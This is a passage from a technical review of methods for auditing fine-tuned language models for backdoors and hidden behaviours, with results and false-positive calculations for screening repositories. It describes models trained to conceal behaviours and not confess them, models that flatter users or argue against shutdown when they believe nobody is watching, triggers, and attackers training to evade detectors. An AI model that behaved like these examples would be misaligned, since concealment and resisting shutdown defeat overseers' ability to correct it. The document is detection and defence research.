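| Attention value | 0.4% | 0.467 | 20–23 | 0.605 | 0 of 25 |

The gate matrices grew most, but patching the down matrices did more to stop the backdoor. Lelle had suggested that the backdoor worked through the gate matrices, but dropped the idea after this experiment and concluded that the MLPs in roughly layers 14 to 25 produce the response to the trigger together, with the down matrix as the strongest single cause.

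The evidence for the MLPs as a group is better than the evidence for the down matrix in particular. The best results for the two matrices differ by only two prompts, and the down matrix has an advantage because of its position. In this kind of MLP,

MLP(x) = W_down( f(W_gate·x) × (W_up·x) )

where f is a fixed function and × multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The down matrix's output is everything the MLP adds to the running vector, so replacing it also removes the effects of the poisoned gate and up matrices. Replacing the gate's output leaves the other two matrices as they were. One would expect patching the down matrix to do more even if poisoning had never changed its weights. Giving the backdoored adapter the clean adapter's down matrices, and leaving everything else alone, would be a more direct test.

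Shone and Dunlap's description of the MLP in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) helps to explain the mismatch. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, its column of the down matrix, to the running vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires. The gate and up matrices determine how strongly it fires. A backdoor could therefore work by making existing neurons fire on the trigger, with little change to the vectors they add. Shone and Dunlap also conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, which fits this account, although nobody has checked it on Lelle's adapters.

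Patching the value matrix in layers 20 to 23 stopped the attack on 8 of the 22 prompts where it had worked, so Lelle goes too far in calling that matrix causally uninvolved. Attention must also play some part, because only attention can carry information from the trigger to the place where the model answers. The base model's attention might do this without fine-tuning. Lelle did not patch the query, key, output or up matrices, so the experiment doesn't settle whether it does.

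A patched model can also stop misbehaving because the patch broke it. All 30 prompts were injection attempts, so a model that answered INJECTION to every message would appear fixed. Running the patched model on harmless messages would show whether this had happened.

The baseline attack success rate was 0.733, although the same adapter reached 100% on the full test set. Lelle attributes the difference partly to the smaller sample, but any sample of prompts on which the attack always works would also give 100%, so either the prompts or the set-up must have differed. The comparison between matrices is still fair, because every test used the same 30 prompts. Lelle also acknowledges that the experiment involves only one clean and one backdoored adapter, and that four-layer windows can blur the location of a peak by up to three layers.

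Lelle averaged the growth in norms over all 28 layers before comparing the matrices, so the experiment doesn't show whether norms grew most in the layers where patching worked best.

### Resetting the weights that contain the trigger's trace

Khilar tested the opposite end of the network, where the weights-only search had picked out words such as "ledger". Restoring every weight that the search scans to its base value left the attack success rate at 0.97, so the search can find the trigger in weights that the backdoor barely depends on.

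Those weights may still contribute to the attack. If two groups of layers can each recognise the trigger, the attack stops only when both are reset. Khilar's ablation sweeps, which disable parts of the model to find which ones the backdoor depends on, suggest this kind of redundancy. No block of four consecutive layers was necessary for the backdoor, but the first eight layers together were. The reset left much of those eight layers in their fine-tuned state, because the search skips every other layer and ignores the attention output and MLP down matrices.

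When several layers can produce the same behaviour, it is hard to find the cause by testing one block at a time. A 32-layer model has 29 blocks of four consecutive layers, but 35,960 possible sets of four layers. Disabling larger groups takes fewer tests but is more likely to damage the model. If removing the fine-tuning from the first eight layers also made clean accuracy collapse, the loss of the backdoor would be less informative.

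Khilar found no essential block of four layers, whereas Lelle nearly stopped a backdoor by patching four layers. The two results are compatible because Lelle's models were LoRA adapters for a classification task, while Khilar's were full fine-tunes that answered questions. Patching also removes more than resetting does, as the example with single numbers showed. Installing backdoors in chosen layers provides a third kind of evidence. Khilar cites *BadEdit*, an attack that edits weights directly. It worked almost perfectly in the middle layers of GPT2-XL and worst when confined to the first ten or last five.

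### How to weight the sites

A detector can give a site a large weight even if the site causes nothing. Suppose the sites' standardised scores are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and a backdoor raises site i by dᵢ on average. The weighted sum that best separates clean from backdoored models gives each site a weight proportional to dᵢ, and the two groups then differ by

√(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

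standard deviations. The site's causal effect doesn't appear in the formula. If poisoning raised the gate score by 2 and the down score by 1, the best combination would separate the groups by 2.24 standard deviations, for an AUROC of 0.94. An auditor who scored only the down matrix, because patching had pointed to it, would have a separation of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76.

Which matrix matters most also depends on which matrices training could change. Z-PEFT, for example, relied most on the value matrices, but the PADBench adapters leave the MLP weights unchanged. Lelle found that at 7 billion parameters the up matrices grew the most, instead of the gate matrices. Lelle expects patching the down matrices to have the largest effect at that size too, but has not tested this.

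Whether a detector has found the cause of a backdoor or only a correlate matters more when the auditor wants to repair the model. By Khilar's figures, resetting the suspicious weights would leave a backdoor that still works 97% of the time, so discarding the model is safer. The distinction also matters when an attacker knows the detector, because a correlate can disappear while the backdoor keeps working. This happened when Khilar penalised the trigger's score during training.

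### Keeping one direction from each matrix

Rank truncation uses an intervention to make hidden behaviour easier to see. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, takes the weight difference in each matrix and keeps only its dominant singular direction. The auditor then questions a model whose weights are

W_truncated = W_base + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

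The idea is that fine-tuning puts the new behaviour in the strongest direction, and that removing the other directions takes away whatever obscures it. Zhong and Raghunathan make a similar assumption in their monitor but keep 20 directions per matrix instead of one.

How much of the update survives depends on its stable rank. The share of the squared norm that remains is

σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²)

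which is 1 divided by the stable rank. An update with singular values 6, 1 and 1 keeps 95% of its squared norm. One with 3, 3 and 2 keeps only 41%, and because its two largest values are equal, the choice of which direction to keep is arbitrary.

The test used AuditBench, a collection of 56 models covering 14 implanted behaviours, all trained not to confess them. Truncation did substantially better than earlier methods on models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents (generated texts written to instil it). It did little better than the baseline on models trained on transcripts of conversations that displayed the behaviour. The difference may arise because learning from documents produces one strong change, while the training against confession lies in weaker directions that truncation removes. Transcripts might spread the behaviour over several directions, so truncation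 removes much of it too.

The same work compared truncation with adversarial decoding, which does not change the weights. Adversarial decoding compares how likely the suspect and a reference model are to produce each token and exaggerates the differences, so that words the suspect would almost never choose appear in the output. It performed as well as truncation, so access to the individual matrices gave no clear advantage on this benchmark. Adversarial decoding can also work without the base model, by using a model prompted to behave safely as the reference.

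AuditBench tests whether a model conceals a behaviour when questioned. Backdoors with secret triggers pose a further difficulty because truncation keeps the input direction v₁ along with the output direction u₁, so a truncated backdoor may still activate only when its trigger is present. The backdoor may also be in a weaker direction. In Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' adapters with 1% poisoning, for example, the output matrix's leading direction rarely revealed the payload. Lelle found that measures of spectral concentration barely separated clean from backdoored adapters (AUROC 0.52 to 0.64) and concluded that the backdoor does not appear as a dominant direction. The evidence does not fully support that conclusion, because poisoning could change what the leading direction does without changing its share of the total.

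### Predicting what a direction would do

An auditor can estimate the effect of each direction without running a separate steering experiment for it. Petrowitsch and colleagues do this with the J-lens, a matrix J for each layer that records how a small change to the running vector there alters the final one, averaged over ordinary text. If fine-tuning has taught a layer to write in the direction u, a small push of size ε along u changes the final running vector by about

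ε·J·u

and the model's output layer translates J·u into a ranked list of words. The simpler logit lens skips J and treats u as if later layers would leave it unchanged.

The experiment tested 12 backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The J++-lens, a refined lens, averages over groups of similar activations and gives less weight to noisy groups. It ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in the top ten for 11 of the 12 models, and ranked that word higher than the logit lens did for all 12.

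The ordinary J-lens improved the target word's median rank across the individual layers in 10 of the 12 models, but it rarely improved the word's rank once the team combined the layers, because it had also raised the same unrelated words in many layers.

These ranks depend on knowing the target word in advance, so they measure the quality of the word lists, not how often an auditor would recognise the backdoor. For a LoRA backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, words associated with refusal seemed to be a sign of the backdoor, but checking the harmless control showed that they were not. Because J is an average over ordinary text, it may give an inaccurate estimate of a direction's effect when that effect depends on the trigger.

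### Training a few parameters and watching what surfaces

Instead of removing something from the suspect, an auditor can train it a little further. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reason that a model which already has a behaviour should need less training to display it openly than a model which has to learn it. They fine-tune the suspect on a few hundred blatant examples, typically for 100 steps, and update only a random fraction p of the trainable parameters. A language model scores the answers to new prompts along the way. The result is

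R = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training all the parameters)

The auditor compares R with its value for models thought not to have the behaviour, or for unrelated behaviours in the same model.

The method does not favour any layer. In the larger models, it trains randomly chosen entries of a LoRA adapter's A and B matrices. At rank 16, even if only 5% of the entries are trainable, about 56% of the rows in each ΔW can change, so the training can reach every matrix that has an adapter. The method therefore provides no evidence about where a behaviour is stored. Repeating it with the same number of trainable parameters in different blocks of layers might provide some.

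The most controlled test used five versions of Qwen3-8B, each of which misbehaved differently when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) indicated that nobody would review its answers. One flattered users by accepting bad arguments, and another argued against being shut down. The control models were trained on the same prompts with good answers. Ten established methods of provoking misbehaviour, with 100 answers for each, could not distinguish the misbehaving models from their controls. Training 5% of the parameters on 450 examples distinguished them for all five behaviours, although none of the examples included the trigger.

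The backdoored models were trained on about twice as many examples as their controls, so they might have become quicker to change, but a second comparison makes this unlikely. When Kane and colleagues trained every model on every behaviour, four of the five recovered nearly all of their own behaviour at 5%, but did not learn the other models' behaviours as well. The exception was the model trained to be lazy, which meant leaving a list of tasks unfinished. No model learned laziness well under the restriction, including the one that already had it.

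The choice of p is critical because neither the suspect nor the control learns anything if too few parameters are trained, and both learn the behaviour if all of them are. The best range was 3% to 10% for most of the Qwen3-8B models and 10% to 20% for seven AuditBench models, which were compared with the Qwen3-14B model they came from. The 200 training examples in the AuditBench test were related to the hidden behaviour but did not show it directly. For a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, for instance, the examples argued for rapid deployment of frontier models. The team had selected these seven models partly because their hidden behaviour was clearly visible before any further training.

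Kane and colleagues also tested models that nobody had deliberately tampered with. A separate large search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it hasn't, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. At p = 5%, R was 0.64 for fabricated code execution and 0.00 for the other two behaviours, which served as controls. This agrees with the search, but the controls may be unusually hard to learn, since safety training probably discourages both. The comparison for Gemma3-27b-it avoids that problem. Gemma tends to express distress in long conversations, and it needed fewer parameters to learn distress than to learn to answer in Greek or fill its answers with references to birds.

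An auditor still has to guess the behaviour well enough to write examples of it, and a positive result does not identify the trigger. Kane and colleagues have not measured the false positive or false negative rate, determined how closely the examples must match the behaviour, or compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Steering along directions that detect

A direction that identifies triggered prompts might seem a good one for switching the backdoor off. Steering changes the running vector x at some layer to

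x′ = x + c·d

where d is the direction and c sets the strength and sign of the push. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built a direction from the six questions behind the sleeper-agent probes that Anthropic had published, which include "Are you doing something dangerous?" Pushing along it worked no better than pushing in random directions. No single push turned off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

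This result is consistent with the probes' high AUROC. Suppose the trigger raises the running vector along two directions, p and q, but later layers use only p to produce the payload. A probe along q would identify every triggered prompt, but pushing the vector back along q would not affect the payload. Some features that *LLM Forensics* found in language-switching models behaved like q.

A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but an auditor would already need to know the trigger to build it. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. A model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a coherent paragraph, so a study that reports a disabled backdoor should also check the model's ordinary writing.

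Qin, Hua and colleagues use steering to look for the trigger when the payload is known. They learn a vector that makes the model produce the payload without the trigger in the prompt, then compare the vector with the features of a sparse autoencoder to find out what it represents. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, not arbitrary strings. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

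## Models trained to read other models' weights

A detector's score can show that a model is suspicious, but not what the model does. Several teams have trained language models to describe this in words, which is more useful than a score when the description is right. An auditor gives one of these readers a fine-tuned model, or just its ΔW, and asks a question such as "What topic were you trained on?"

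### Making a fine-tuned model describe itself

In Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), the weights never become input in the usual sense. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, instead train a LoRA adapter that an auditor adds to the suspect model. Each matrix then becomes

W_base + ΔW + ΔW_DIT

and the combined model answers questions about what ΔW changed. To train the adapter, the team makes many fine-tunes with known behaviours, adds the same adapter to each, and adjusts it until every combined model gives the right description. There is no separate combining rule. The fine-tuned layers all add to the running vector as usual, and the model's own later layers turn the result into an answer.

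For the main test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each with its own hidden topic and trigger. One model, for example, brought up basketball only if the message began with "Your SEP code is 432". The other models had different digits. The team trained DIT on 4,660 of the adapters and tested it on the remaining 100. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 5 by how close it came to the true topic. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

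| Method | Code as trigger | Invisible character at the start | Invisible character anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 1.21 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Guessing from 20 ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.69 | 2.31 |
| DIT | 4.76 | 4.66 | 4.58 |

DIT's training data did not include the invisible characters, so it had not simply learned to recognise SEP codes. It also worked on adapters of rank up to 64 and on full fine-tunes, though less well on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B.

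But DIT could identify only the payload. When Goel and colleagues retrained it to report the trigger, a three-digit code, instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test codes right on any of five base models. Random guessing would be expected to get about 0.5 of the 500 answers right. They tentatively suggest that a model can describe a payload by partly activating it, whereas reporting the trigger requires working backwards from a detector to an input that activates it.

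DIT also failed to transfer between kinds of training. A second version, trained on fine-tunes that had each learned about one invented news event, scored 4.22 at stating the headline but 1.22 on hidden topics. The hidden-topic version scored 1.25 on headlines. All 100 test models in the main experiment had a hidden topic, so that experiment's scores don't show what DIT would report about a model without one.

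### The concealed behaviours in AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark other researchers used for rank truncation, provides a harder test. Its main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with hidden behaviours that include flattering the user, inventing citations, opposing AI regulation and secretly favouring a particular country. The team taught each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or 40,000 synthetic documents. They then trained each model not to confess, either by showing it only answers that hide the behaviour or by using KTO, which also penalises confessions. This concealment training produces a second adapter, which the team adds to the first, so ΔW contains both the behaviour and its concealment.

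The benchmark scores an investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than a model that reads weights. The investigator chats with the model under test, usually with one extra auditing tool, and then writes ten predictions of the hidden behaviour. A run succeeds if any of the ten matches. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which uses another language model to write many passages of raw text for the model under test to continue.

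Some tools produced good evidence on their own but did not help the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes underused a tool, couldn't separate signal from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A weight-reading model that answers in plain language might avoid the last problem.

### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, extended DIT to Llama 3.3 70B and a much wider range of training examples. They made 682 fine-tuned models of eight kinds, from harmless quirks to backdoors, and typically trained each adapter on six or seven of the kinds. They also added a round of DPO to teach the adapter to prefer accurate reports to invented ones. The AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59% of runs when it used this adapter.

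Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method. But the text-completion tool had already reached 58.0% in the benchmark's own results, without first training hundreds of models. The adapter's advantage on AuditBench could therefore be as small as one percentage point.

The adapter's main weakness is that it reports behaviours from its training set when the suspect model doesn't have them. Its answers also depend on the mix of models in that training set. Including models with harmless roles lowered its average rate of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples made it less likely to predict harmful behaviour.

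In a test on two models that deliberately underperform, the adapter reported some form of underperformance in 33.0% of its answers. It also did so in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models without that behaviour, so a single such report only about doubles the odds that the behaviour is real. Asking the same model a hundred times would not provide a hundred times as much evidence, because the answers are likely to share the same mistakes.

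The adapter also tends to miss what triggers a behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models that comply with harmful requests only when those are written in a secret cipher. The adapter's reports led to the right behaviour at least once for seven of the nine, but never mentioned the cipher.

The number of layers the reading adapter changes matters surprisingly little. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer did 68.9% as well as a rank-16 adapter in every layer. Single-layer adapters worked best near the middle of the model and worse in later layers. This shows where adapting a single layer best gets the model to report its hidden behaviour, but not where that behaviour is located, because all of the suspect model's fine-tuned layers stay active whichever layer the adapter changes.

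### Turning an adapter into tokens

A LoRAcle takes ΔW as its input and never runs the suspect. *LoRAcles*, presented at ICML in 2026, describes the approach, and the model card for a *LoRAcle* built on Qwen3-Coder-30B gives the recipe. In each of the 48 layers, it covers the seven usual kinds of matrix and keeps 16 singular directions for each. For matrices that take in the running vector, these are the input directions (the v vectors). For the attention output and MLP down matrices, they are the output directions (the u vectors). The total is

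16 × 48 × 7 = 5,376 vectors

Each vector gets its own position in the LoRAcle's prompt, as if it were a word. After the LoRAcle's layer 1, the code adds the vector to the running vector h at that position:

h′ = h + ‖h‖·d

where d is the direction scaled to length 1. The LoRAcle's attention can then relate any direction in any layer to any other, so training determines the combining rule.

This format scales every direction to length 1, which removes the singular values. The LoRAcle's input therefore identifies the strongest direction in each matrix but not how much stronger it is than the others, and it omits the norms that Lelle measured. The recipe also computes the directions from ΔWᵀΔW or ΔWΔWᵀ. Neither product changes if ΔW becomes −ΔW, so an adapter and its exact opposite would produce the same input.

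Each layer of Qwen3-Coder has 128 parallel MLPs, called experts. According to the model card, averaging the experts' updates before extracting directions weakens the signal about a hundredfold, because opposite changes cancel. The recipe instead sums ΔWᵀΔW or ΔWΔWᵀ over the experts, which prevents this cancellation.

### Learning from ordinary documents

LoRAcles can learn from adapters that contain no planted behaviour. The developers train each adapter on a small set of ordinary web documents, then train the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents from the adapter's weights. The training data for *LoRAcles* has about 27,600 such sets, and the examples shown contain between 1 and 22 documents each. One adapter was trained on advice about managing asthma, and the target answer includes inhaler technique and wet mopping. For the Qwen3-Coder version, each adapter was trained for only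 16 steps.

The LoRAcle could answer fluently without using the weights, so its developers also test it with the wrong ones. On 181 new adapters, the average loss on the correct answer was 1.80 with the right adapter's vectors, 2.49 with random vectors and 2.68 with another adapter's. On average, each token of the correct answer was therefore about 2.4 times as likely with the right adapter's vectors as with another adapter's.

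This check is needed because a LoRAcle that ignores the weights can still write plausible answers. According to *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*, another version, made for OLMo 3, at first did equally well whichever adapter's vectors it received. Doubling the strength at which the code inserts the vectors fixed the problem.

According to its card, the Qwen3-Coder LoRAcle usually identifies the subject but may attach a fact to the wrong person or organisation.

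### How much the grading matters

*LoRAcles* claims the best results so far on AuditBench. Published scores for individual versions vary widely, partly because their developers count success differently. On Hugging Face, ceselder (2026), who publishes many of these versions, reports in *blessed_run_2* that one for Qwen3-14B gave at least one correct answer in six tries for 78.6% of the 56 models. Only 56.0% of its individual answers were correct.

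Neither figure can be compared with the 59% for introspection adapters, because that result comes from an investigator working on a different base model. The developer also chose this version based on its scores on the same test sets. After five more training cycles, its success rate at naming triggers had fallen from 60% to 35%. In notes on another version, *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, ceselder says that grading against loosely worded descriptions of the hidden behaviours raises scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5.

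That second version was also tested with different numbers of directions per matrix. It identified 5 of the 56 AuditBench models with one direction, 20 with 16, 24 with 48 and 18 with 64. With 32 directions, it identified 20 models in one test and 27 in another, so the best number is uncertain. With only one direction, rank truncation can reveal many of the behaviours learned from documents, but it requires running the model. The LoRAcle experiment kept every layer, so it doesn't show which layers matter.

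*LoRAcles* also claims to be the first tool with real success describing triggers that have a meaning. The first version above named the trigger for 12 of 20 new backdoors when given four tries at each, but only 30% of its individual answers were right. A trigger such as "the user asks for help with spelling" may be easier to recover than three arbitrary digits because it corresponds to a concept the model already has.

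More training data may not help with triggers. In *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*, increasing the number of training adapters from 2,500 to 25,000 raised the share of correct answers on AuditBench from 4.8% to 9.8%, but lowered it on the trigger test from 15.0% to 6.2%. The trigger test had only 20 backdoors, so the drop may be noise.

### Reading every weight of a tiny network

LoRAcles need a base model to subtract from the fine-tuned one. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) presents a method that doesn't, but the models it examines are one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters. Each row of each weight matrix becomes one token, with a label that identifies the matrix, and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answers questions about the full set of tokens.

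They trained this model on about 4,400 networks without backdoors, many of which had harmless defects such as neurons that never fire. To test a suspect network, they ask 13 fixed questions, convert each answer into an anomaly score and average the scores, so the auditor again gets a single number. The table compares the method's AUROC on four attacks with those of two simpler detectors.

| Attack | Norm of all weights | Hand-designed detector | Weight Oracle |
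|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger at the start | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Trained to look normal | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Trigger at the end | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
| Weak backdoor | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |

The hand-designed detector looks for changes in the attention value and output matrices. It does well when the backdoor relies on those matrices and poorly otherwise. The Weight Oracle is more consistent. In a separate test on the first attack alone, the Weight Oracle scored 0.93 and the hand-designed detector 0.752, so it is unclear which is better on that attack. In that test, the Weight Oracle caught 94% of backdoored networks at a threshold that also flagged 20% of clean ones.

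Kabra and colleagues then blanked out one matrix at a time. Blanking out the attention output matrix lowered the AUROC the most, but only by 0.04. They conclude that the evidence is spread over several matrices, but the matrices could also be repeating the same evidence, as with Z-PEFT's layers. The study used only one layer per network, so it can't show how to combine layers.

An earlier experiment in the same study shows how a model trained to read weights can appear to work without using them. Kabra and colleagues had the Qwen model reproduce a whole MLP calculation in one step. Its accuracy plateaued at 45%, and a classifier with no access to the MLP's weights did just as well.

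### General-purpose models as readers

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave networks' weights to Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's general-purpose model, without specially training it to read them. Most of the networks played games or generated simple data, but one test resembled an audit. Kundu made three pairs of small Gemma models, each with one honest model and one sycophantic model (inclined to agree with the user), and asked Claude to identify the sycophantic one without running either. Claude could analyse the weights with Python and had the models' vocabulary.

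It chose correctly in all six runs, two for each pair. Guessing would get all six right one time in 64 if the runs were independent, or one time in eight if both runs on a pair always gave the same answer. In the study Kundu was replicating, GPT-6 Astra failed in all four attempts from weights alone. Choosing between two models when the behaviour is known is much easier than auditing one model for an unknown behaviour.

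Claude was less reliable when asked what a network had learned from. Three small language models had been trained on Python code, Japanese in Latin letters and English, respectively, and Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs. However, it correctly identified all ten untrained networks as untrained.

### Hidden layers and final outputs

Another kind of reader runs the network on a set of inputs, called probes, and predicts a property of the network from its responses. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proposes HiddenProbe, which uses the output of every layer instead of the final output alone. The paper reports that HiddenProbe beats earlier probing methods on standard benchmarks, which typically consist of small networks, such as ones that each encode an image.

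The theory explains why hidden layers help. If a layer computes f(W·x + b), and an auditor can see both its input x and its output y, then

f⁻¹(y) = W·x + b

If a layer has 100 inputs, each row of W and its constant contain 101 unknowns, so 101 probes are generally enough to solve for them. The same probes work for every layer at once. For a network with three such layers of 100 units, the guarantee that uses only final outputs requires 60,601 probes, one more than twice the number of parameters.

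This supports keeping information from many layers when an auditor compares activations, but it has little bearing on reading weights, because someone who has downloaded a model already knows every parameter and needs to find out what the parameters do. The proof for MLPs also excludes activation functions that give the same output for two different inputs, such as the SiLU function in Qwen and Llama.

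In the same paper, Sarangi and colleagues prove that two networks that use the simple ReLU function can agree on every probe in any finite set and still disagree on some input between the probes. This result is closer to the backdoor problem, because a backdoored model can likewise pass every test that lacks its trigger.

### Checking a description

An auditor can test a description, unlike a score, by questioning the model. If the description is that the model favours one country, the auditor can ask about that country and compare the answers with the base model's. A wrong description may waste only a few minutes. But the model may still have the behaviour even if the auditor can't reproduce it, because the description may identify the payload correctly but omit the trigger.

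Training a reader takes many fine-tuned models. Shenoy and colleagues made hundreds, and the Qwen3-Coder LoRAcle was trained on about 13,400 adapters. Each reader works only with its own base model, but once it is trained, reading another adapter takes little compute. An auditor with only one model to check could instead run many prompts through that model, which did nearly as well as a reader on AuditBench.

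The auditor also needs a clean reference set to interpret the reader's descriptions. The auditor should ask the reader the same questions about ordinary fine-tunes of the same base model and count how often it reports something alarming. If it flags one clean model in five, a single flag is only a reason to run more tests.

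## Use on public repositories and against informed attackers

A company vetting one adapter can tolerate a false alarm, since it can discard the file and choose another. A repository that screens every upload has a harder job, because if backdoors are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate will flag far more clean adapters than backdoored ones. Public repositories also contain a much wider variety of harmless models than any laboratory test, and some uploaders may know how the detector works.

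### What a repository contains

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues designed their detector for repositories such as Hugging Face, where running every adapter would take too long. But they trained all the adapters in their study themselves. No published study appears to report a verified backdoor that a weight-based detector found in a public repository. Such backdoors may be rare, or the detectors may miss them, and only a large scan with careful follow-up could show which.

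One very large scan looked for a threat other than backdoored weights. According to iXBT's *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a security specialist named Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which users had downloaded 2,428 times. The attackers had hidden malware or instructions in the model files and chat templates (the text that sets how a program formats each prompt), not in the learned weights, so a detector that reads only ΔW would have missed all five. The scan gives no estimate of how many models have backdoors in their weights.

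Harmless models can also look very strange to a weight-based detector. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the direction in their activations associated with refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. In its simplest form, abliteration changes each matrix that writes to the running vector by

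ΔW = −r rᵀ W_base

where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. This update has rank 1, so its concentration is 1 and its spectral entropy is 0. By the simple-rule argument, that is exactly what a backdoor should look like, and a detector that relied on concentration would flag every model made this way. If someone had also added a backdoor, the extra directions would lower the concentration and make the model look less suspicious. An auditor would need other abliterated versions of the same base model as the clean reference set.

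The 20-number detector got its perfect score on a much less varied test set. The 50 clean adapters for each base model come from four data sets, all also used in the calibration set, and share one rank and one layer. Only the random seeds and the samples of training data are new. The measured false positive rate applies to adapters of that kind, and the rate on real uploads could be much higher.

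### How many flags would be false

Even for adapters of that kind, 50 clean examples can't establish a low rate. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance of no false alarms among n independent clean adapters is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 50 the limit is about 5.8%. None of the 150 clean adapters across the three base models caused a false alarm, which limits the average false-alarm rate of the three detectors to about 2.0% if the tests are independent. Likewise, a detector that catches all 50 backdoored adapters in a test might still miss up to 5.8% of similar ones.

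Suppose a repository holds 100,000 adapters, of which 100 have backdoors, and the detector catches all 100 with a false positive rate of 1%. It will also flag 1% of the 99,900 clean adapters, or 999. Only 100 of the 1,099 flagged adapters have a backdoor, about 9%. In general, if a share π of the adapters have backdoors and the detector catches a share t of those,

share of flags that are correct = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

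The next table varies only the false positive rate, keeping the 100 backdoored adapters and the perfect detection rate. The last column shows how many clean adapters a detector would have to check without a false alarm to establish each rate with 95% confidence.

| False positive rate | Clean adapters flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Clean test adapters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.82% | 5,814 | 1.7% | 50 |
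| 1% | 999 | 9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 91% | 29,956 |

Researchers could train 3,000 small clean adapters, since PADBench already contains 13,300 adapters in all. Making the clean adapters as varied as real uploads would be harder.

The figure of 100 backdoors in 100,000 adapters is an assumption. If backdoors in weights were as rare as the malicious files in Düzgün's scan, about one model in 654,000 would have one. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would then flag about 32,700 clean models in the scanned collection to find five backdoored ones. For half its flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to be about 1.5 in a million, and proving that would take nearly two million clean models.

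The detector can still be useful when most of its flags are wrong. In the example, a flag raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to 9%, which is reason enough for a user to choose another adapter. But a repository that removed all 1,099 flagged adapters would punish 999 honest publishers.

### Adding a second check

A repository could instead use the weights to choose which adapters to run. If the second check takes ten minutes per adapter on one GPU, checking the 1,099 flagged adapters would take about eight days, compared with nearly two years for all 100,000.

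Candidates for the second check include Lelle's list of test phrases and Microsoft's scanner. The threshold for Lelle's list carried over to two other base models. *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner works best on backdoors with fixed outputs. The table assumes that the second check catches 83% of backdoors, as Lelle's did on the small Qwen model without any RFC phrases. It also assumes that the check wrongly flags 5% of clean adapters, except in the third row.

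| Procedure | Backdoored adapters flagged | Clean adapters flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| Both checks must flag | 83 | 50 | 62% |
| Both must flag, but their errors overlap | 83 | 300 | 22% |
| Either check may flag | 100 | 5,944 | 1.7% |

The second check cuts the false alarms from 999 to 50, but 17 backdoored adapters now get through. The third row shows the result if the second check wrongly flags 30%, instead of 5%, of the clean adapters that the first check flagged. This could easily happen, because a harmless adapter trained on an unusual phrase might have odd weights and also answer oddly when the phrase appears. The repository therefore has to measure the second check's false positive rate on clean adapters that the first check flagged, because its rate on ordinary clean adapters could be misleading.

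When both checks must flag an adapter, the second can't catch a backdoor that the first missed, so the first check should have a fairly low threshold. Raising its false positive rate from 1% to 5% would increase the number of clean adapters flagged by both checks from 50 to about 250, if the checks' errors were independent. That may be worthwhile if it catches more backdoors.

The policy in the last row, rejecting an adapter if either check flags it, suits a company examining one adapter for an important system. Lelle's results on the small Qwen model support this policy, because the spread of norms caught every backdoor that the behavioural scores missed. For a whole repository, it would produce nearly 6,000 false alarms.

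*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026), published in November by the security company CrowdStrike, presents a two-stage scheme as a way to detect backdoored LoRA models before deployment. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in such detection, having added a scanner for such models to its Falcon security platform in 2025, according to Techzine's *CrowdStrike introduces tools to block malicious AI models*. Nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of the two-stage scheme. Such a test would need to use adapters that CrowdStrike did not make and report each stage's errors separately, as well as how often both stages wrongly flag the same clean adapter.

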